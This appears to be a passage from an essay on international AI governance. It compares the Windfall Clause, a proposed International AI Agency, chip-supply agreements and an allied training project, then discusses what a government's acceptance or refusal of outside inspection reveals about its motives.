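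Companies might sign the Windfall Clause because each thinks it unlikely that it will ever have to pay much. A court could enforce the promise as a contract, but a government that took over the company could set the contract aside. Companies also revise voluntary limits on their profits. OpenAI once capped its first investors' returns at a hundred times what they put in, with the rest going to its nonprofit, and dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. The clause also deals only with money. A Peruvian might receive a payment from the company that won the race, but she would have no influence over how much risk it took to win.

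Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the body that inspects nuclear sites. It would check that countries regulate their largest training runs, and would also promote access to AI and the sharing of its benefits. A second agreement would deny advanced chips to countries that the agency had not certified. This could work because so few companies make the chips. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, whereas each of the nuclear-related goods that governments control has between 6 and 59 worldwide.

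Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies carry out the largest training runs in a joint project with companies. He thinks this would be more legitimate and less adversarial than a project run by one state or by large technology companies, and the last phase of his plan is to reach agreements with adversaries. He estimates that by 2030 a training run could need as much power as a city of a million people and cost more than almost any company could afford. Most countries would then have to rely on someone else's AI, so the terms of a joint project matter to them.

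These proposals would bind importers of chips much more tightly than the United States, which dominates their design. But Taiwan manufactures most of the best chips, and one Dutch company makes the machines that print them. If the Taiwanese and Dutch governments were voting partners, they could withhold supplies from an American government that broke the rules, although Taiwan depends on American protection and might not dare to. Belfield expects his institutions to take years or decades, and people who expect AGI within a few years may think that too slow. He also assumes that computing power will keep driving progress. Chinese developers, with far fewer chips, have stayed within about half a year of American ones, so a chip agreement might constrain them less than he hopes.

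| Proposal | What outsiders would get | Influence over how much risk the leader takes | Who could hold the leader to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's coalition | Benefits of AI and, for members, chips | Members coordinate safety rules, others have none | Members to some extent, nobody outside |
| Windfall Clause | A share of very large profits | None | Courts in the company's own country |
| International AI Agency | Access to AI and a share of its benefits | Inspection of the largest training runs | Other governments, if the leader admits inspectors |
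| Agreement on chips | Assurance that importing states accept oversight | Little, if the leader makes or designs the chips | Countries that supply chips and machines |
| Allied project | Joint control for partners, little for others | A vote for partners, if the terms provide one | Partner governments |

How a government responds to such terms is evidence about its motives. If it wants a democratic lead because that would be best for humanity, sharing benefits and accepting outside checks would help it achieve that. If it wants dominance for its own sake, the same terms would require it to give up much of what it wants. Sincere governments are therefore more likely to accept them, and acceptance is stronger evidence of sincerity when the terms are more demanding. Suppose that four in five sincere governments, but only one in five insincere ones, would let foreign inspectors into their laboratories.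 Acceptance would then multiply the odds that a government was sincere by four. But if nearly every government of either kind would sign an unenforceable promise, signing it would be almost no evidence of sincerity.

Refusal is more ambiguous, because a sincere government might have good reasons to refuse. Inspectors can be spies, and a partner with a veto could block a safety measure as easily as a reckless experiment. The government might also expect China to sign and then cheat. An American who, like Keller's patriot, can't be sure of her own reasons could imagine that China had accepted the same terms and that inspectors could verify its compliance. If she would then agree, she was worried about cheating. If she would still refuse because the United States might lose its lead, she wants the lead for its own sake. Beijing should face the same question, because its insistence on national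 sovereignty is hard to reconcile with letting foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres.
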